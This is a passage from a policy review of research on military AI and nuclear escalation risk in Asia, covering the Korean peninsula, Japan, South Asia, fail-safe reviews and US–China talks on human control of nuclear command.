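Choi hopes that South Korea can use its standing in AI to set international standards that indirectly press North Korea to accept basic safety norms. She doesn't explain how this pressure would work. Standards usually spread because states that ignore them lose trade, aid or reputation, and North Korea has accepted heavy losses of all three to keep its weapons. It would also not be alone in refusing, since China, its main partner, endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023 but not those of 2024 and 2026.

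The content of the standards is also a problem, because a rule that slows a decision to strike favours the side that loses less by waiting. North Korea fears losing its missiles in the first hours of a war, and its 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy endangers its command system. Its leaders may see South Korean advice to slow down as an attempt to make the Kill Chain more effective.

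Standards might have more influence by restraining South Korea. If Seoul promised that no automated system would select North Korean command posts as targets, and trained its forces accordingly, Pyongyang would have slightly less reason to fire early, whether or not it signed anything. But Pyongyang might not believe the promise. North Korea also has an interest in preventing an accidental or unauthorised launch, which is a better starting point for talks than outside pressure.

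In *Nuclear Faultlines and South Korea's Choices*, Malik (2026), who teaches in Islamabad, proposes a larger role for Seoul as the leader of a regional dialogue on military AI and nuclear risk. Malik finds the existing forums inadequate. The Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia lacks the necessary members and mandate, ASEAN-led forums avoid confrontation by design, and US–China talks exclude South Korea from decisions about a war in which it would be central. Malik argues that the region needs procedures that still work when automated systems are engaged and communications are failing.

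The criticism of the forums is persuasive, but the case for South Korean leadership is less persuasive. South Korea has the technical skill and a great deal at stake, but it is also a party to the dispute, with an American alliance and a programme for striking North Korean missiles before they are launched. China declined to endorse the text of the REAIM summit that Seoul hosted in 2024, which suggests that South Korea has limited influence over reluctant powers. Seoul could still gather willing states and draft procedures for others to adopt later.

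### Japan and Australia

Japan faces three nuclear-armed neighbours, China, North Korea and Russia, and can't recruit enough people to keep track of them. Its defence ministry adopted an AI strategy in July 2024 and guidelines for responsible use in June 2025. The plans cover target detection, threat assessment, logistics and cyber defence. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, finds that progress has been modest. The forces need more data centres and electricity, software engineers are scarce nationwide, and a cautious bureaucracy resists reorganisation. Hinata-Yamaguchi advises Tokyo to decide first what its forces must be able to do, and then which AI would help.

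For Japan, escalation would begin with an ambiguous provocation. Chinese, Russian and North Korean forces often stage intimidating manoeuvres nearby, and an AI surveillance system may not be able to distinguish these from the start of an attack. Even if a human makes the decision, faster analysis encourages quick action and lowers the threshold for shooting. Hinata-Yamaguchi thinks the region's volatility matters more than the technology or anything Japan does alone.

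That may understate Japan's role. The paper lists counterstrikes among the missions AI will support but doesn't discuss them further. Japanese strikes on launchers in North Korea or China would raise the entanglement problem Zala describes.

Hinata-Yamaguchi calls for regional norms on oversight, safety and transparency, but accepts that full transparency is implausible because AI will be embedded in the most secret military systems. States could reconcile the two positions by disclosing their procedures and keeping the technology secret. Japan could explain who must approve a strike, or how it tests a system before use, without revealing what its sensors can detect. Rivals could not verify these explanations, so the benefit would depend on whether Japan's conduct at sea and in the air matched them.

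Australia is further from any nuclear decision, but its forces could fight beside American ones. According to APLN's summary, Aina Turillazzi's paper finds that Australia funds military AI largely through its budgets for data networks and command systems. Turillazzi wants Australia to keep adopting AI while ensuring that commanders can control it in a crisis.

### India and Pakistan

India created a Defence AI Council under its defence minister in 2019 and has since added automated air defences, AI-assisted surveillance and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target. Pakistan has less money but is pursuing the same technologies. In February 2026, its air force's Golden Eagle exercise combined crewed aircraft and strike drones with cyber and electronic warfare. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, argues that these technologies can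 affect nuclear risk even if they never enter nuclear command, simply by changing what leaders believe about their chances of surviving an attack.

Khan fears an escalation that starts with an air-defence crew that has seconds to judge a radar track. The track may be false or may show a militant group's drone, but people tend to trust a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias. The crew fires, the other side retaliates, and the exchange grows before political leaders can step in. If surveillance has also convinced one government that its missile units are exposed, it may feel pressure to act first.

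#### The conflict of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. On 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at what it called militant camps. Both sides then used drones and missiles on a large scale. On 10 May India struck Nur Khan airbase in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the division that runs Pakistan's nuclear forces, and a ceasefire followed later that day. Fabricated satellite images and a fake recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread online in the hours after the Nur Khan strike, according to *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), an article on the opinion site Modern Diplomacy.

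Malik writes that AI-enabled weapons and drones escalated the conflict between India and Pakistan faster than political mechanisms could contain it, and credits Pakistan's restraint and outside intervention with keeping it below the nuclear threshold. India's government, by contrast, described its first strikes as measured and non-escalatory, and says it agreed to the ceasefire with Pakistan's military without a mediator.

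The conflict is weak evidence for the claim about speed, since neither Malik nor Khan identifies a decision that AI hurried, and the fighting stopped within four days. It is much better evidence of entanglement, because India hit a military airbase with conventional weapons and Pakistan's leaders had to consider whether their nuclear command was the real target. That danger would have existed without AI. The fake recording shows what anyone can now circulate during a nuclear crisis, but nothing suggests that either government acted on it.

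Khan's recommendations suit this kind of conflict. Both governments should restate that humans will control nuclear launches, which neither disputes. They should open a channel for drone incidents, to establish quickly what crossed the border and who sent it. Automated air defences should require a second confirmation before widening their list of targets during an unclear alert, though crews could still shoot at the first intruder. The two governments could also agree informally not to launch cyberattacks on the networks around nuclear command.

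The two governments are further apart on autonomous weapons in general. Pakistan wants a binding treaty, while India prefers voluntary norms that leave its technical options open. Each position serves that government's interests, because a treaty would limit India's larger programme more than Pakistan's.

#### AI inside India's nuclear systems

Patil and Rawat, in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, warn that using AI in nuclear command could lead to faulty judgement and false warnings of attack. They also examine how AI could influence India's arsenal. They argue that competition among the United States, Russia and China drives the automation of warfare, with consequences for everyone else. They recommend stronger risk reduction and fail-safe measures.

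The danger of a false warning depends on doctrine. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a government that plans to retaliate only after an attack doesn't need to act on a warning. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts value China's own promise for the same reason, because it simplifies command and relieves time pressure. Pakistan has made no such promise. India's promise gives less protection if Pakistan doubts it, or if Indian leaders come to fear that their forces would not survive to retaliate.

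#### Is the arms race inevitable?

Akhtar uses "technological determinism" to mean that strategic pressure leaves each state little choice but to copy the one ahead of it. In this chain, China responds to American forces, India to China's, and Pakistan to India's. Indian governments reply that they must plan for two nuclear-armed rivals, and that the conflict with Pakistan begins with militants who operate from Pakistani territory, protected by Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan denies sponsoring the militants.

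The chain explains why restraint between India and Pakistan alone is so difficult, since India will not accept limits that leave it weaker against China. But Akhtar herself says that Pakistan isn't trying to match India's numbers of weapons, which means that it has some choice, so the chain doesn't show that an arms race is inevitable. The two sides also agree on some points. *Emerging Technologies and Southern Asian Nuclear Deterrence* (Akhtar and Sethi, 2024), written jointly by a Pakistani and an Indian, concluded that new technologies were setting off an arms race among the region's several pairs of nuclear rivals.

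Akhtar's most distinctive worry is that India could, without using physical force, disrupt Pakistan's communications and flood them with disinformation until civil unrest threatens to break up the country, as war did in 1971. Pakistan's leaders might then consider using nuclear weapons even though no army had crossed the border. Outside mediators, accustomed to watching troop movements, would have less time to intervene.

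She proposes that India and Pakistan agree on what deterrence means to each of them and promise "no first use" of cyber operations, including espionage, that could undermine it. The promise covers too much to be credible, because both states spy on each other's networks and neither could prove who broke the promise first. The narrower understanding Khan proposes on nuclear command has a better chance, because each side would notice a serious intrusion there and has the most to lose from one.

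### The missing countries

The programme has no paper devoted to Russia or North Korea. APLN lists none on the programme's page or on its *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* page, which includes both newer and older work. The United States has no paper of its own either, although it comes first in the chain Akhtar describes and appears in nearly every other author's account.

Russia is a Pacific nuclear power, and its neighbour Japan regards it as a threat. In a later article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jiang (2026) proposes bilateral dialogues among Washington, Moscow and Beijing that would cover new technologies. The programme's own papers contain little on which new technologies Russian forces in Asia are adopting.

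The gap on North Korea weakens the argument more. Choi's warning depends on how Pyongyang would interpret South Korean AI, and her hope for standards depends on what Pyongyang might accept. A study of North Korean military writing and exercises could partly test both. Without one, South Korea's military planners have to guess how North Korea would react.

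## What does the network propose, and have governments taken it up?

Most of the advice in the programme's papers comes from individual authors. The network itself has backed one idea, the fail-safe review, in which a state examines its own nuclear safeguards. It promotes these reviews with NTI, which supports the project, and the Grandview Institution, a think tank in Beijing. The United States has held two, and no other government has announced one.

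### How a fail-safe review works

A review needs a mandate from the top of government. The US Department of Defense commissioned the first American review, which ran from 1990 to 1992. Congress authorised the second by law in December 2021 and told the reviewers to model it on the first. They worked from 2022 to 2024. According to participants in a Beijing meeting summarised in NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, a review succeeds only if leaders commit both to holding it and to acting on its recommendations.

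The government then chooses reviewers who know the nuclear forces but no longer run them, such as retired officers, scientists and defence officials. People who work in a missile force or a weapons laboratory see mainly their own part of the system, so they can miss faults that involve more than one part. Suppose country B's air force guards its launch computers well, and a separate agency guards the warning network, but both buy the same component from one supplier. Neither has much reason to notice that a single tampered component could affect both systems, but a reviewer with access to both might.

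Reviewers also depend on staff who are willing to tell them what is wrong, as American participants stressed at a March 2025 workshop described in NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*. Staff have to know that nobody will punish them for raising a concern and that whatever they disclose will stay classified.

According to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, American fail-safe reviewers examine personnel security, military practices, laboratories, command systems, secure communications and the supply chain for components. They look for weaknesses that could let someone interfere with the weapons or, at worst, cause one to be used. A Nuclear Posture Review, by contrast, sets American strategy, including what the weapons are for and how the forces are kept ready. Routine security checks cover some of the same areas as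 a fail-safe review, but they lack outside reviewers and don't examine the system as a whole.

When the network took the idea to China, participants in the first Beijing meeting thought a review might also cover strategy, including force posture and "no first use" policies, as well as devices that destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*. A government will find it easier to accept a review of locks, cables and suppliers than a review of whether its missiles should be ready to fire on warning. But the broader review could do more good, because better locks do not help a leader who has six minutes to judge a false alarm.

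Carrying out the recommendations takes the longest. After the 1990–92 review, this took several years and spanned two presidencies. In October 2025, NTI was planning to urge the US government to implement the 2022–24 findings, which suggests that much remained undone.

The United States declassified part of the first review but nothing from the second. The Biden administration reasoned that if it published anything, other states would think they had to publish too and would be discouraged from holding reviews at all. That argument is sensible, but without publication outsiders can't judge how much the second review achieved. Nothing on the public record supports a claim as strong as the one NTI made after the first Beijing meeting, that reviews alone "would dramatically reduce nuclear risks".

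### The dialogues with China, India and Pakistan

The network and its partners have held six meetings in Asia on the idea since October 2024. The European Leadership Network has run similar workshops in France and Britain, according to APLN's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific*.

| Date | Meeting | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Beijing | Support for reviews in principle; several rival Chinese definitions of "fail-safe" |
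| February 2025 | New Delhi | Indian participants generally accepted the value of independent reviews |
| March 2025 | Pakistan, online | Pakistani doubts about secrecy and proof |
| October 2025 | Beijing | Outline of a work plan, including a P5 statement |
| May 2026 | Pakistan, online, Track 1.5 | Idea of smaller reviews of a single technology; talks on a joint programme |
| November 2026 | Beijing | Work on principles for reviews; discussion of AI |

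These results come from NTI, which campaigns for reviews, so they probably show the meetings in a favourable light.

#### China

The Chinese participants had trouble translating "fail-safe". One suggested phrase meant preventing the loss of control over nuclear weapons, and another meant managing the consequences of a nuclear weapons accident. A government that adopted the second meaning could claim to have a fail-safe policy without doing anything to prevent a mistaken launch.

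In 2025 the American side sent people whom Chinese officials would take seriously, including James Ellis, a retired admiral who once commanded US nuclear forces. The delegation also met China's foreign ministry, NTI reported. The partners then planned a third dialogue for about October 2026 and hoped to raise the talks to Track 1.5. The dialogue took place on 9 and 10 November 2026. NTI describes the Chinese participants as experts and former officials, whereas current officials had attended the first two meetings, so the upgrade doesn't seem to have happened. NTI reported no Chinese commitment to hold a review.

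#### India

Indian participants answered that their country's posture already makes an accident less likely. India's no-first-use promise lets it keep its forces on low alert and its weapons "de-mated", with warheads stored apart from missiles. The participants added that South Asia differs from the United States in its technology and in how far nuclear and conventional systems overlap, and that these differences should determine what a review covers and how often a country holds one.

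Keeping warheads separate from missiles, or de-mating, is a good safeguard on an ordinary day because a thief or a rogue officer can't launch a warhead that isn't on a missile. It is much weaker in a crisis, when India might join the two and would then rely on safeguards that its crews seldom use. De-mating is also difficult on a submarine, which has to carry its warheads to sea if it is to retaliate from there. Pakistani experts raised the region's new nuclear-armed navies as a possible subject for reviews. At least one Indian author has since taken the idea of reviews further. In September 2026 the network published a paper by Sanjay Mahindru on the form that a review mechanism for India might take.

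#### Pakistan

The Pakistani participants asked how a state could prove it had held a review if it kept all the results secret. They also pointed out that sharing the findings might show a rival where to attack. The Americans replied that each government could decide what to disclose, including whether it had held a review at all. This approach would protect secrets but would not let a state prove it had held a review. The Pakistanis concluded that only bilateral or multilateral measures could make fail-safe commitments credible.

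The discussion was more practical by the second workshop. NTI's summary of the May 2026 dialogue notes that only a few people in Pakistan can see risks across the entire nuclear system from day to day. The participants also suggested "modular" reviews, which would test how one technology or programme behaves alongside the rest of the system in a crisis. Their example was AI, which the American review of 2022–24 examined. The technology has since changed so much that Washington might want to redo that part. There is a strong case for doing so, because the reviewers finished before AI agents carried out break-ins like those of mid-2026.

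A modular review would be cheaper than a full one, and a cautious government could use it as a trial, but officials might stop there. The same participants argued that the worst risks come from several systems interacting, and reviewers whose mandate covers only AI may not get access to the radar or communications link it depends on.

### Can a secret review reassure a rival?

On its project page, the network promotes reviews as steps that a state can take alone, without "any negotiation, treaty, or verification". This is their great advantage now that arms control has almost stopped. A state that finds and repairs a fault in its own warning system makes both itself and its rivals safer, whether or not the rivals do the same.

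Syed Ali Zia Jaffery, deputy director of the Lahore centre that co-hosted both Pakistani workshops, argues in APLN's *Failsafe Reviews* (2026) that a review can also serve as a confidence-building measure. He thinks that a Chinese review would somewhat ease American worries about China's lack of openness, and that published reviews would show states without nuclear weapons that the nuclear powers take the risks seriously. Yet he also says that each state should be free to keep its findings secret, and the network's partners have made disclosure optional. Most of the confidence he hopes for would come from disclosure, because a review can't reassure states that don't know about it, and a bare announcement that one had taken place would reassure them only a little.

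Another reason for reviews, Jaffery writes, is that states want their nuclear weapons to be "available for use whenever they are required". A review that fixes a weakness in B's command network makes an accidental launch less likely but also a deliberate one more dependable. This is still usually good for stability, because B's leaders no longer have to fear that a cyberattack will stop them from retaliating.

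Reviews do little to prevent deliberate use. Bunn says a leader might use nuclear weapons to save a regime from defeat, win an important offensive victory or force an enemy to give way. In each case, the sensors, codes and chain of command could all work perfectly. Reviews can help only where a leader's decision rests on an error, such as a false warning. Frank O'Donnell, a senior research adviser at the network, accepts that reviews can't replace high-level talks between Washington and Beijing, according to APLN (2025).

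### The appeal to the five nuclear-weapon states

On 13 February 2026 the network and four partner organisations published their appeal to all nuclear-armed states for stronger safeguards. The 75 signatories included a former commander of India's nuclear forces, Amit Sharma, and a former chief of Pakistan's army, Jehangir Karamat. APLN's *Group Statement* (2026) is mildly worded and says that stronger safeguards "could include" fail-safe reviews. It also states as fact, without offering evidence, that adversaries, including non-state groups, can already launch cyberattacks that might disrupt nuclear command. This claim goes further than most research on cyber operations.

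Their most specific request was that the P5 consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures, linked to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Review Conference that April. The P5 do not appear to have made one. On the conference's opening day, the foreign minister of France, which chairs the group, listed topics for the five to discuss that year. The published list includes measures to reduce strategic risks but does not mention fail-safe reviews. P5 officials met in New York in the week of 5 October, and none of the five governments has said publicly what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

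Three of the P5 states came closer to taking up the proposal in November, when Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on the 19th and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement the P5 had endorsed in 2022. But according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they set out no steps for managing nuclear risks, so they made no promise to hold reviews. The new dialogue would be an obvious place to discuss them.

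### Sethi's seven safeguards

Fail-safe reviews are a way of finding weaknesses. Sethi's brief on AI and deterrence proposes particular rules, which Sethi thinks would help even if states adopted them one by one, provided they were fairly open about it:

1. Keep an air gap between launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support, so that no data link joins them.
2. Use AI only to support human judgement, and perhaps forbid it to generate policy options in advance.
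3. Ban autonomous weapons from delivering nuclear warheads.
4. Give humans more room to intervene at every stage and slow things down.
5. Ban AI applications that can maliciously manipulate data in NC3.
6. Prohibit cyberattacks on NC3 and on crisis communication channels.
7. Maintain secure and trusted channels for communication in a crisis.

Some of these proposals would require states to give up very little, and others a great deal. Russia, for example, could not accept the third without abandoning its Poseidon drone, which Sethi describes as autonomous.

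The air gap would stop malware from spreading from a warning computer to a launch computer, and it would stop a faulty warning program from sending a launch order itself. But people could still act on a false warning. If the program wrongly reports forty incoming missiles, an officer reads the figure on a screen and tells the president, who may then give a valid order through a launch system that works correctly. Sethi sees this problem, and the second and fourth safeguards are meant to deal with it, but they depend on leaders being willing to doubt a machine when they have very little time. A second, independent source of warning would probably help leaders more.

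The ban on cyberattacks against NC3 has a different weakness, which is that nobody can verify it. Inspectors can't count the intrusions a foreign intelligence service has prepared the way they count missile silos. Only the victim is likely to find a breach, and it may keep quiet to avoid revealing how it did so. A ban would still give a government a reason to forbid its own cyber forces to enter such networks, which might prevent some dangerous operations. But it could also make the discovery of a breach more alarming. If state B finds state A's code in its command network after both have signed, B may conclude that A broke its word because it was preparing for war.

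Sethi admits that nobody could verify a pledge to keep humans responsible for nuclear decisions either, and relies on each state's interest in avoiding a crisis it can't control. But that interest is weakest in a state that believes its new technology has given it an advantage.

### Which institution would do the work?

A ban on cyberattacks also requires some way of deciding who broke it. Gatra Priyandita, who wrote on Southeast Asian cyber norms for the programme, discusses collective attribution, in which several governments jointly name the state behind an attack. A joint accusation is harder to dismiss as propaganda, and it is safer for a small state than making the accusation alone. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, would find this difficult because it works by consensus, so a member with close ties to the accused state could block the accusation. None of its members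 has nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power that found an intruder in its command network would be unlikely to show them the evidence. Collective attribution seems better suited to attacks on Southeast Asian ports or power grids, though using it there might make it more normal elsewhere.

The network's members disagree about whether the region's existing institutions can do this sort of work. In the survey of early 2026, 54 per cent wanted policymakers to develop new approaches to reducing risk and 46 per cent preferred to strengthen existing mechanisms, a difference of four people among 46 replies. Those who preferred existing mechanisms named the ASEAN Regional Forum most often, followed by the East Asia Summit, but the two together made up only just over half of the answers. APLN reports that a former diplomat who favoured new approaches called the Regional Forum "likely to remain ineffective".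 However, North Korea belongs to the Forum, an advantage that is hard to replace. Supporters of new approaches suggested a security mechanism for Northeast Asia, a coalition of middle powers, and a revival of the Six-Party Talks on North Korea, which stopped long ago.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have gone furthest on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use them. Two months earlier, the United States, Britain and France had joined about sixty countries at a summit in Seoul in affirming human control where AI is used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

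The UN General Assembly tried to make this principle a general expectation. Its resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems that include AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour; China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against. RSIS summarises their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution omitted risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage these systems.

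Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision to fire. The resolution also covers the systems that shape that decision, including those for warning and planning. The nuclear powers may sincerely object to the wording, but their votes suggest they don't want outsiders to set rules for those systems.

The United States and China have since begun to discuss AI directly. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, two scholars from a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing published proposals for the talks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Jiang wanted the two sides to agree on what human control means, as in the paper for the network, and also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style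 safeguards for AI risks* (2026) also reports doubts about hotlines, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

After the September summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China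 leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

No public record connects the network to any of these steps. The closest thing to a link is Jiang's call for a hotline for AI incidents, made at most a few weeks before Washington announced a channel for them. But Jiang made that proposal through the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and the two governments had already planned their AI talks by then.
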